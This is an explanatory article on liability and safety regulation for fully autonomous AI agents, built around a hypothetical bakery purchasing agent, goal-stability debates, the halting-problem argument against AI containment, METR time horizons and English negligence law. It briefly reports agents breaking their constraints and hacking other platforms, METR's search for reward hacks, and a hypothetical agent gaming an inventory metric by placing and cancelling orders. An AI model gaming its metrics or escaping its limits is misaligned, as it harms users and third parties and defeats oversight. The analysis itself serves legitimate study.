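# Fully Autonomous AI and the Regulation of Hazards Nobody Foresaw

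## What full autonomy and an uncontemplated hazard are

A fully autonomous AI agent is a software system that works out the steps towards a goal and carries them out without a human approving them. Such agents already book flights, operate office software and buy things. Because nobody checks each step, an agent can do harm in a way that its makers and users never thought about. The risk of such harm is an "uncontemplated hazard", a phrase from Kovac's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021), a law-and-economics paper. Legal scholars disagree about whether existing law can cope with these hazards. They disagree about liability, the duty to compensate a victim, which courts enforce after the harm, and about safety regulation, such as standards, licences and bans, which applies before any harm. The debate predates today's agents, and the European Parliament passed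 a resolution on civil-law rules for robotics in 2017.

A small bakery might hand its purchasing to an AI agent. The owner tells it to keep the storeroom stocked and stay within a monthly budget. The agent compares suppliers, places the orders and pays. The AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs tried something similar in 2025, when they let an AI system run a small shop for a month, as Abungu notes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), an article on American negligence law. People disagree about whether an agent like the bakery's counts as "fully autonomous".

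### Three meanings of "fully autonomous"

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) defines a fully autonomous AI system as one that can make decisions and put them into effect without human approval. The bakery's software qualifies if it places orders itself, but not if it only suggests orders and the owner clicks "buy", even if the owner stopped reading the suggestions months ago. Reed and colleagues see this rubber-stamping as a clear risk, and they leave it to the firm to prevent it through training and procedures.

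Reed and colleagues then separate choosing the goal ("goal autonomy"), which stays with the human user, from choosing the means ("solution autonomy"), which goes to the agent. The bakery's owner decides that the storeroom should be full, and the agent chooses the supplier, brand and day. The agent can also change its plan when prices move and bring in other AI systems to help. Solution autonomy is enough to cause surprises, because the owner can know exactly what the instruction was without knowing what will be delivered.

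Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face define full autonomy more strictly in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They use a five-level scale of how much control has passed from people to the system. Abungu numbers the levels from 0 to 4.

| Level | What the model does | Who is in control | What it might do for the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, simple processor | Has no influence on what the program does next | Human | Tidies the wording of an order the owner wrote |
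| 1, router | Picks between paths that programmers laid down | Human decides how functions run, system decides when | Sorts staff messages into "reorder" and "ask the owner" |
| 2, tool call | Picks a tool and the inputs to give it | Human decides what the functions do, system decides how they run | Fills in the supplier's form for more flour |
| 3, multi-step agent | Decides whether to go on and what to do next | Human decides which functions exist, system decides which to use, when and how | Checks stock, compares prices, orders, pays and follows up a late delivery |
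| 4, fully autonomous agent | Creates and runs new code | System | Writes its own program to get into a supplier's system that nobody connected it to |

The bakery's agent, as described, is at level 3. Reed and colleagues would call it fully autonomous because it acts without approval, but Mitchell and colleagues would not.

The top level is less clear than the table suggests. Plenty of coding tools create and run new code, and nobody thinks of them as free of human control. Mitchell and colleagues add in their text that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes a short script to sort flour prices, inside a folder it cannot leave, does not meet that condition. Abungu seems to read the scale this way too, since his examples of level 3 include Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool that can set teams of sub-agents to work on a large body of code. In April 2026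 he wrote that no level 4 agent was yet publicly available. By July, Reed and colleagues were warning that an agent may break free of its constraints, and they cited a report in *The Times* about an OpenAI agent that had hacked a rival platform by itself. An agent's constraints may therefore fail, whatever level its maker advertises.

Philosophers mean something stronger still. "Autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, reserves "full autonomy" for an agent that decides its own final goal. By this standard a self-driving car is not autonomous, because someone else decided that its purpose is to drive safely from one place to another. The bakery's agent would qualify only if it decided to give up stocking the storeroom and, for example, pursue knowledge instead. Totschnig argues, against the prevailing view, that an AI with a general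 understanding of the world might change its final goal. He claims that this is possible in principle, and says he does not mean that anyone can build such a system today.

In practice, a system can be autonomous in one of these senses but not another. An agent can write code that breaks its limits while pursuing the goal its owner set, and an agent that chose its own goals might still have to ask before spending money. The legal difficulty arises even with the weakest form of autonomy, acting without approval, and "full autonomy" is best read that way unless an author says otherwise. Readers who take the term to mean a machine with its own purposes will think the problem is more remote than it is.

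### Who stands around the agent

At least four parties are connected to what an agent does. In Reed and colleagues' terms, the developer creates and trains the underlying model, and the deployer adapts it for a particular use. The deployer here is perhaps a software company that sells purchasing agents to food businesses. There may be several deployers, one building on another's work. The user puts the finished system to work. In the example, the user is the bakery, which is also the agent's principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. The affected third party, whom Reed and colleagues call the "recipient", experiences the result but had no part in producing it.

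The European Union's AI Act uses these words differently from the academic literature, which can confuse people who read both. In the Act, the "provider" is the developer and the "deployer" is what the literature calls the user, so the bakery would be a deployer.

Each of these parties knows something the others don't. The developer knows the model's limitations and how it tends to fail, but not what people will use it for. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they tailor the model to the setting where harm will occur. The user understands that setting best but may never hear about the failures the developer found. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor fully understands how the system works.

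### Liability after harm, regulation before it

If something goes wrong at the bakery, a court may have to decide which of these parties pays, and it has several rules to choose from.

Negligence is liability for harm that a person or firm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim must also show that the harm was a foreseeable result of that failure, so a developer or user can argue in its defense that nobody could have predicted what the agent did.

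Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for an activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. American courts apply it to blasting with explosives, for example.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. According to Abungu, courts and policymakers in the United States seem increasingly open to treating AI systems as products. But a "defect" is hard to define in software whose makers never specified its behaviour in detail.

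Safety regulation starts before any harm occurs. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for instance, sets up certification for self-driving vehicles and their operators, and Reed and colleagues describe part of it as effectively a driving test for the vehicle. A regulator who writes such a test needs some idea of what could go wrong on a road. A court's task is easier in one respect, because the harm has already happened and can be identified. But liability is also meant to make people careful beforehand, and people don't take precautions against a danger they haven't thought of.

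### Hazards that nobody had identified

An uncontemplated hazard is a possible harm that the makers, users and regulators of a system had not identified when it was deployed. Whether they could or should have identified it is a separate question that usually decides a negligence case.

Suppose the bakery's usual cleaning product is out of stock, so the agent orders a cheaper one, an acid descaler. An employee puts it on the shelf next to the bleach, both containers leak, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas, which reaches the flat upstairs and puts the tenant in hospital. Any chemist could have warned against storing acid with bleach, the developer may have known that its model substitutes products freely, and the baker knew what was on the shelf. The hazard was still uncontemplated because nobody had put these facts together. When knowledge is spread along a supply chain in the way Reed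 and colleagues describe, hazards of this sort can arise without exotic technology.

The tenant's injury was a familiar kind of harm with an unexpected cause. People have long hurt themselves with cleaning chemicals, and only the agent's shopping decision was new. Abungu's examples are similar. In one, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In another, an agent that controls household devices switches on an electric stove while the resident is asleep, and something flammable nearby catches fire. The dangers of delayed surgery and unattended stoves were already well known. Kovac cites research on a harm without physical injury. The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that pricing algorithms consistently learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with each other. Buyers overpay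 as they would under a traditional cartel, without the sellers having to meet.

A harm of an unknown kind differs from an overlooked path to a known danger, because nobody has identified the danger itself. The doctors who took the first X-ray pictures in 1896, for example, had no reason to suspect that the rays could cause cancer.

Courts have long treated the two differently. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case decided by the House of Lords, workmen had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and the vapour exploded, badly burning a boy who had been playing there. The boy won because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. Lord Morris said that failing to envisage "the precise concatenation of circumstances" behind the accident did not excuse the defenders. Lord Pearce agreed that requiring too much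 precision would be unfair to the victim, but said that a defender is not liable for an accident "of a different type and kind" from anything foreseeable.

Under that rule, the tenant above the bakery has a decent case, at least on foreseeability, and the first X-ray patients would have had a poor one. But a "kind" of harm can be defined as broadly or narrowly as one likes. Practically any injury is foreseeable when described as "physical injury", but the accident was not foreseeable when described as "chlorine poisoning after an automated substitution of descaler". Abungu expects victims to exploit this by describing the risk in general terms, and defendants by emphasizing the particular chain of events.

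It is also hard to say how much of the problem comes from unknown kinds of harm. Nearly all the examples in this literature, real or invented, involve familiar harms that come about in surprising ways. Unknown kinds may be rare, but they could equally be missing because nobody can give an example of a harm that nobody has thought of. Any argument that rests on such harms therefore has to be made without examples of them.

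### Kovac's thesis in outline

Kovac argues that liability alone will not control these hazards. Economists expect liability law to deter careless or dangerous conduct and to insure victims against loss. If AI evolves in ways its designers did not intend, Kovac writes, both functions may fail because the people and firms involved may be "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award or, in his wider use of the term, confident that no court will hold them liable. They would then take too little care. For Kovac, controlling hazardous activities therefore comes down to designing efficient safety regulation in advance. He also thinks lawmakers should fit AI into existing legal categories rather than create a new electronic legal personality, which would let an AI system hold rights, own assets and answer a lawsuit in its own name. By "AI" he means a system that is independent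 and can learn by itself, interact, take autonomous decisions, adapt to its environment and develop "emergent properties", behaviour that nobody programmed but that appears when the system runs. Its code leaves it some room for decisions, and humans do not entirely control the result. This is close to what Reed and colleagues call full autonomy and does not require anything like Totschnig's self-chosen goals. But the definition includes unpredictability, so someone still has to show that a given agent is unpredictable enough to meet it.

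Kovac takes his list of these systems' risks from the German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner. In Teubner's *Digital Personhood* (2018), the "autonomy risk" comes from decisions a software agent makes on its own, like the choice of descaler. Teubner counts an agent as legally autonomous when it pursues its own goals and makes decisions that nobody can predict. But his agents conclude contracts on behalf of a principal, so "own goals" cannot mean quite what it means in Totschnig. The "association risk" comes from close cooperation between people and software. If the baker asks for "something stronger", the agent offers three products and the baker rules out one, it becomes arbitrary to say whose decision the purchase was. The "network risk" comes from close integration between computer systems. Suppose the supplier's sales agent proposed the substitute and a third company's delivery agent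 combined it with the bleach order. It may then be impossible to find the actor who caused the harm, or even to trace the cause.

Teubner would respond to these risks by giving software agents a limited legal status tailored to the role they play, whereas Kovac opposes creating any new legal person.

Kovac is not entirely consistent about the kind of AI he means. He says he focuses on narrow AI, systems that handle a limited range of tasks, but he often writes of "superhuman" AI, and his abstract opens with "super-intelligent" AI. His argument doesn't depend on such abilities, though these terms may make it sound like science fiction. An AI purchasing agent of ordinary ability can order the wrong descaler, and a small bakery can easily lack the money to pay for the resulting harm.

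## Why an autonomous agent may do what nobody foresaw

Kovac's argument applies only to agents that really are unpredictable, and the bakery accident doesn't prove that the bakery's agent was. A developer with a chemist on staff and some time might have thought of the descaler and the bleach. If surprises come with autonomy itself, there must be a reason why more care beforehand would not prevent them. Philosophers have looked for that reason in the way an agent understands its goal, and computer scientists have looked for it in a theorem about what one program can determine about another. A more mundane possible explanation is that agents learn and now do long jobs with nobody watching.

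### Whether an agent keeps its goal

Many writers on the long-term risks of AI have held that a rational agent will keep whatever final goal it starts with. Totschnig calls their reasoning the "finality argument" and finds it in the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. A final goal is the one an agent pursues for its own sake, and its other goals are steps towards it. In software it is usually a "utility function", a rule that scores every possible outcome. According to the argument, the agent judges each action by how much it helps the final goal, and giving up that goal is also an action. An agent whose final goal is to make paper clips would make fewer of them if it no longer wanted to, so a rational agent would never give up the goal. Only a higher goal could justify the change, and by definition nothing ranks higher than a final goal.

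If an agent's final goal never changes, its purpose is predictable even when its methods are not. In Bostrom's paper-clip scenario, people give an AI the final goal of making paper clips. The AI improves itself until it far surpasses them and, because it keeps that goal, converts the whole universe into paper clips. By the same reasoning, an AI with the goal of serving humanity would go on serving it for ever. A regulator could then inspect the goal once, before release, and rely on that inspection from then on.

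Totschnig discusses two objections to the finality argument that he considers inconclusive. One is that people change their ultimate aims, so machines might too. A woman who has given all her efforts to a political cause may abandon it and devote herself to her family. Defenders of the argument answer that she never had a final goal. Evolution gave people many drives, and different ones prevail at different times, whereas programmers can give a machine a single clear purpose. The other objection is that the ability to reconsider one's goals looks like a mark of intelligence, and turning the universe into office supplies looks like madness. Bostrom answers that an AI need not share human ideas of what is mad. Totschnig grants that both answers have some force. Both objections reason from what people are like, so it is fair to reply that a machine isn't a person.

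The objection that Totschnig calls decisive doesn't depend on human nature. The finality argument assumes that what an agent believes about the world is separate from what it wants, so it could learn any amount without its goal changing. Totschnig argues that the two aren't separate, because an agent can only understand its goal through its understanding of the world. As that understanding develops, the meaning of the goal may change.

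He uses the example of paper clips, following the philosopher Steve Petersen. Suppose the AI is about to use up all the paper, and all the people who might have clipped it, as raw material. A bent piece of wire may no longer count as a paper clip if there is nothing left to clip and nobody to do it. Given the same instruction, an AI that still treats the wire as a paper clip would carry on, while one that doesn't would stop long before the universe was full of wire.

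Its makers might try to avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes instead of using the word "paper clip". Totschnig replies that technical terms rest on theories, and theories change. Since 1983 the definition of the metre has depended on the speed of light in a vacuum, so even "two centimetres long" presupposes some physics. If an engineer today received an order that mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, she would have to discard it or guess what its author would have wanted.

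The bakery's agent could go wrong in the same way on a small scale. It can't see the storeroom, so in practice it keeps the storeroom "stocked" by keeping the figures in the inventory program above a minimum. Suppose it discovers that the program counts goods as in stock once a supplier confirms an order. It could then keep the figures up by placing orders and cancelling them later, without stocking the storeroom. Defenders of the finality argument could insist that the goal is still the same because the owner's instruction hasn't changed, but that does little to help anyone predict what the agent will do.

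Totschnig also claims that learning may lead an agent to reject its goal. He argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, including that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it. It would then adopt only the goals that its own values supported, whatever goals its makers had given it. He considers this argument incontrovertible, which is too strong. An agent might understand that nothing justifies making paper clips and still make them, just as people can understand the rules of etiquette without caring about them. It would drop the goal only if it already cared about justification, and his opponents deny that it must care.

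Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paper-clip AI and the hope of keeping a superhuman AI under control are both unfounded, but his argument supports the claim about control much better than the claim about paper clips. If nobody can predict how an AI will come to interpret its goal, nobody can rule out that it will take it to mean making ordinary wire paper clips.

The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, also rejects the finality argument, but on more modest grounds. The argument assumes that an agent can tell which of its actions would alter its utility function. To be certain of this, the agent would need a perfect model of the world, which would have to be as complex as the world itself. Without one, an agent that would never knowingly change its goal may still change it by accident. For example, it might install an update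 to run faster and find that the update also changed its utility function.

Dennis adds that practical systems often don't look for the best action. A system short of time or memory may settle for an action that scores high enough. It may also prefer a small, safe gain to a large, risky one, or give certain rules priority over any score. She thinks an agent that reasons in these ways could even deliberately alter its utility function.

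Dennis disagrees with Totschnig about what full autonomy requires. An AI might have the permanent top-level goal of serving humanity, and make paper clips only until people have enough of them, then switch to something more useful. Dennis expects Totschnig to deny that this AI is fully autonomous because its top-level goal is fixed. She thinks many people would call it fully autonomous, and she doesn't think the question is settled in philosophy. She also leaves open the possibility that designers could give such a system permanent values. It might then be both very flexible and reliably friendly if the designers could specify their own values accurately, but she says that how to do this is not well understood.

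The finality argument requires an agent that has one well-defined goal, chooses purely by that goal, and foresees how its actions will affect itself. Totschnig needs an agent that learns widely enough for the terms of its goal to shift, and for his stronger claim it must also care whether its goals are justified. Dennis needs only an agent that makes mistakes and has some way of altering its own utility function. Every real system makes mistakes, so her position is the easiest to defend.

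If either of them is right, a check at release doesn't establish how the agent will behave later. It is less clear how much this matters for the agents now in use. In 2020 Totschnig exempted existing systems because each had a fixed understanding of one narrow domain. A self-driving car, for example, could learn only about road traffic. The agents of 2026 have a wider range, since the same model can write software, buy flour and discuss phlogiston. But developers generally finish training a model before they release it, and what an agent learns afterwards comes mostly from the material it reads and the notes it keeps. Such learning is enough for the trick with the inventory program, but it isn't evidence that any agent has examined its purpose and chosen another.

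### What the halting problem rules out

A theorem seems to offer firmer support than these arguments about goals. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no program can reliably tell harmful programs from harmless ones. A journal published a version in 2021, and Kovac cites the work. The paper is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the brightest humans, but the core of its proof doesn't depend on intelligence. It relies on Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Computer scientists call this the "halting problem" and describe such problems as "undecidable".

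The proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. Given any program R and any input D, it always finishes, and it correctly answers whether running R on D will harm humans.
2. Take any program T, with an input I, and ask whether T ever stops. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program called HaltHarm that has two instructions. It runs T on I, and then it does something that harms humans.
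4. HaltHarm gets to its second instruction only if T stops. So it harms humans if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
5. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If the answer is "harmful", T stops. If the answer is "harmless", T never stops.
6. The same method works for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, and therefore the checker doesn't exist.

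A purchasing program could test whole numbers one after another, looking for an exception to an unsettled mathematical conjecture, and order bleach and acid descaler for the same shelf if it finds one. Anyone who wants to know whether this program is dangerous has to find out whether the conjecture is true. A checker that could always tell whether a program is dangerous would have to settle every conjecture of this sort.

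Alfonseca and colleagues then call a superintelligent machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it run otherwise. They assume that the machine can simulate any program and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. Such a strategy would need a program that checks for harm, which is impossible, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

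The theorem depends on the words "and lets it run otherwise." No guard can stop every harmful program without also stopping some harmless ones, but a guard can stop every harmful program if it is allowed to be overcautious. The crudest such guard stops everything. A better one lets a program through only if it has found a proof that the program is safe, so it also blocks many harmless programs. The theorem does not establish how many harmless programs a guard must block.

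The theorem also concerns all programs at once, and much may still be provable about a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues mention formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program has the properties its makers want. Engineers apply it to restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling. They reply that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless, because it needs the state of the world as its input if it is to help with epidemics or climate change. That may be true, but an agent that orders supplies for a bakery doesn't need to help with such problems. A small program placed between the agent and the suppliers could refuse any order for a product that isn't on a list of forty approved ones. An engineer could verify that program completely without understanding the agent.

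Alfonseca and colleagues used the "busy beaver" problem to show how hard it is to inspect even tiny programs. The problem is to find, among very simple machines with a given number of internal states, the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. At the time of their paper, nobody knew the answer for five states. The best candidate stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about forty other machines seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, but the general problem remains undecidable.

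Ordinary software is subject to the same limits. Alfonseca and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, by which any non-trivial question about what programs compute is undecidable in general. For example, no general method can determine whether a program accepts exactly one password, yet people log in every day. They acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, though people are confident "for all practical purposes" that it won't. They doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence, but say computability theory can't answer that question.

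So the theorem supports Kovac's argument less than its title suggests. It supports the claim that no developer or regulator will ever have a test that sorts all possible agents into safe and unsafe ones. It can't show that a given agent is unpredictable, which is what his definition of AI requires, and it gives no reason to treat an AI differently from a spreadsheet. It also fits poorly with his call for safety regulation designed in advance, because if harm were impossible to predict, the people writing the regulations couldn't predict it either.

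His case is stronger without the theorem, because the accident that put the tenant above the bakery in hospital did not result from an undecidable question. Alfonseca and colleagues open their paper with a remark by Turing that fits the accident better. Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to decide what to expect.

### Learning and long runs

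It is harder to calculate what a system will do when nobody wrote down its behaviour. The developer of a modern agent chooses the training material and a way of scoring results, and the behaviour comes out of the training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a news item about METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. This suggests that surprises will tend to come from what the score leaves out. It is easy to score whether a storeroom is full, but the score will cover whether the things in it are safe next to each other only if somebody thought to include that, in which case the hazard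 was foreseen.

Agents also find unintended ways to score well on tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's search of its test runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent earns credit without doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. METR needs this search even though it designs its tasks to have clear criteria for success and specifies them much more tightly than a shopkeeper would.

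Meanwhile, the tasks have become long. METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon". The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals, mostly programmers and other technical specialists, to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives an agent the same tasks and works out how its success rate falls as they get longer. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer results on public models. Newsroom America reports that METR had added tasks that take people far longer, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. It also reports that the length of task leading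 models could complete had doubled every four months on METR's original plot.

Sixteen hours is two working days. A human contractor would normally have spoken to the client by then, whereas a fully autonomous agent has no need to. Suppose each step the agent takes has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing damage that nobody thought of. The chance of at least one such event is then 2% after 20 steps and 63% after 1,000. Real steps are not independent, which can make things worse. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers new problems. The agent's later actions depend on what it finds along the way, which nobody could have known at the start.

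It would still be a mistake to read a time horizon as a measure of risk. For one thing, it isn't the time an agent can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon describes how hard a task is rather than how long the agent runs. And a 50% success rate is far below what most businesses would accept. METR's curve has the form

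p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b were 1, a value chosen purely for illustration, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

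Nobody knows whether the curve is accurate at reliabilities that high. METR (2026) explained in a January note that it cannot estimate time horizons at 99% reliability with its present tests. It would need around 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task length, with almost no errors in the tasks. If the tasks were not diverse and realistic enough, they might leave out the type that the agent fails at in actual use. A hazard nobody foresaw is likely to arise in the remaining 1% of cases.

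The main problem is that the horizon is based on successes and failures, and neither is the same as harm. An agent that gives up halfway has failed without hurting anyone. The bakery's agent succeeded, since it kept the storeroom stocked and stayed within the budget. Estimating risk requires knowing what an agent can reach, how often it does damage and how bad the damage is. METR's self-contained software tasks were not designed to measure these.

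The figures are also rough. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, added to its results in December 2025, was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Doubling the horizon therefore represents different amounts of progress at different lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30, for example, is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

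Horizons on real work may be far shorter too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own November tests found that models had weaknesses in work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

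On long runs, an agent that is good at carrying out a plan but poor at judging it may be more dangerous than one that is poor at both, because nobody would leave the second one alone for long. Progress also reduces the need for supervision more slowly than one might hope. METR expects that an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work.

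### Employees and animals are unpredictable too

People can't predict exactly what a new assistant will do or which visitor a dog will bite, but they are willing to hire assistants and keep dogs because they know roughly what goes wrong and how often. The same could be true of AI agents. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that a descaler would leak next to the bleach, but anyone could have predicted that a purchasing agent would sometimes buy the wrong thing, and that the wrong chemical can hurt people. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a boy burned by paraffin won his case on much the same distinction, between foreseeing a kind of harm and foreseeing exactly how it would happen.

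Undecidability gives no special reason for alarm about AI, because it applies to people too. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and eraser, "subject to strict discipline", is in effect a universal machine. The theorem therefore also applies to a bookkeeper. No general procedure can decide what she would end up doing under every possible set of instructions, and nobody considers this a reason not to employ her.

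An autonomous agent's changing goals seem less dramatic when compared with those of employees. Employees reconsider what they are living for, sometimes in the middle of a contract, and businesses survive without predicting each change of heart because they limit what each employee can do. A purchasing clerk who stops believing in the work can do only as much damage as the clerk's budget allows. The same limit would work for an agent, as long as the agent couldn't get around it.

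Learning and long runs are harder to dismiss in this way, because trust in employees and dogs rests on knowledge that people don't yet have about agents. Some of that knowledge comes from long acquaintance. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years, and dogs change little from one year to the next. By contrast, METR added six models to its published results between 4 February and 8 May 2026. A firm that has just learned how one model tends to go wrong may be using a different one by the summer.

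People also infer what an employee can do from what else the employee does well, and with agents that inference often fails. A person who can finish a five-hour programming job can almost certainly make coffee, but METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. Horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work. A baker who has seen an agent handle the accounts well therefore has very little evidence about whether it can read a hazard label in a photograph.

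Kovac expects self-driving vehicles to greatly reduce the number and severity of accidents, but he argues that the accidents that remain will not be the ones a reasonable human driver could not avoid. He quotes the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, who warns that an AI might miss a freak event that any human would have recognized. If that is right, a century of records about human drivers is little help in predicting which accidents self-driving vehicles will have.

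Some failures recur whenever an agent attempts the same task. METR looked at how an agent running GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failure therefore often depends on the task rather than on luck, and repeated testing can reveal such failures. This helps users whose tasks resemble those tested, but other users can't tell in advance which of the three groups their task belongs to.

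Thousands of businesses may run the same model, so a fault in it can affect all of them, whereas a clerk's blind spot affects only one employer. If the model treats any acid as a fair substitute for any other, it will do so in every business that uses it, and many accidents may happen before anyone sees the pattern. But once someone does, the developer can correct the fault everywhere at once, which no employer can do with staff.

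The comparison with employees and animals is therefore better for predicting what kinds of harm an agent may do than how often it will do them. Wrong orders are foreseeable, and so are break-ins to other companies' computers, which AI agents carried out in July 2026. But a baker deciding how closely to watch an agent, or an insurer deciding what to charge her, also needs to know how often these harms happen and how much they cost. An insurer can consult years of claims for dog bites, but there are none for a model that came out last month.

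## How negligence and product liability depend on foresight

A court hearing a negligence claim must decide whether somebody should have foreseen the harm and done more to prevent it. The claim can fail at several points if an AI agent behaved in a surprising way, though at fewer than some critics of negligence law suggest. In principle, product liability depends less on foresight, because the maker of a defective product is liable even if it was careful. But in much of Europe, makers can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect.

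A second accident involving the bakery's agent helps to compare these rules. The agent wants to buy yeast at the lowest price, so it looks for suppliers whose websites let anyone reserve stock for an hour without paying. It reserves yeast from all of them and renews each reservation just before it expires. One supplier, a small company the baker has never heard of, has a warehouse system that moves reserved yeast out of the cold store for collection. Nobody collects the yeast over a long weekend, and it spoils. The supplier's website also turns real customers away, and the flood of reservations corrupts its order records. The supplier wants compensation from the baker, the software company that sold her the agent, or the developer of the underlying model, none of whom had ever considered that reserving yeast could ruin it.

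### Negligence, step by step

We can test this claim against English law, which a panel of lawyers recently reviewed. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, consulted on a draft statement about non-deliberate AI harms in January 2026 and published the final version on 7 July. The statement doesn't bind the courts, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that they will consider it. Vos told the Law Gazette that few cases have reached the courts, so they have little other guidance. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce's main conclusion is that English law can generally deal with these harms without a special regime for AI.

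The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in an AI supply chain. But the yeast maker has no contract with anyone involved, assuming a free reservation doesn't create one, so it would have to sue in negligence. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, it must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. In practice, foreseeability also matters before that last step.

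People owe a duty of care only to those they could foreseeably harm. The model's developer is the hardest of the three to sue. A general-purpose model has so many uses that it may be hard to show that any one of them was foreseeable, and the Taskforce thinks the developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Companies that build narrower applications are more exposed to liability. The developer of a tool for reading medical scans, for instance, may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to spot, and harmful. The company that sold the purchasing agent is in a similar position, since it knows that its product will deal with suppliers. The Taskforce thinks that if the company sends out updates that address risks, a court is more likely to find that it has assumed a duty. A&O Shearman notes that this gives companies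 a reason not to send updates, but doubts that it will matter much, since failing to send them carries legal risks too.

The surprise weakens the yeast maker's claim most on breach, where it must prove that the baker took less care than a reasonable person in her position would have taken. The baker will say that no reasonable baker studies the warehouse systems of companies she has never dealt with. American developers have a similar answer, according to an essay in the magazine Noema, because they are liable only if they omitted a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the injury. Few precautions are well established for a new kind of agent.

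The yeast maker could instead argue that the baker's careless act was letting the agent run all weekend with nobody watching, not failing to think about warehouses. The Taskforce considers it likely to be negligent for a professional to leave an AI system's outputs without human oversight. If courts applied that view to businesses in general, using a fully autonomous agent could be a breach in some settings, whatever the agent went on to do. The harder case is one where reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (October 2026), Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at the firm Carter Ledyard, considers whether negligence is an adequate framework for that case. Everybody might have been careful, and the yeast maker would bear the loss.

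English law makes an exception for a few relationships, such as a hospital's with its patients, but not a bakery's with a stranger. The hospital owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate, so it may be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable step to check the tool.

Factual causation doesn't depend on foresight. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened but for the breach. With AI, the difficulty is finding the evidence. Asking the agent why it kept reserving yeast may not help because, as Reed and colleagues note, a language model will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The Taskforce suggests running simulations with different inputs or safeguards to see what changes. It also thinks courts could draw inferences against a defendant who created the uncertainty by failing to keep records.

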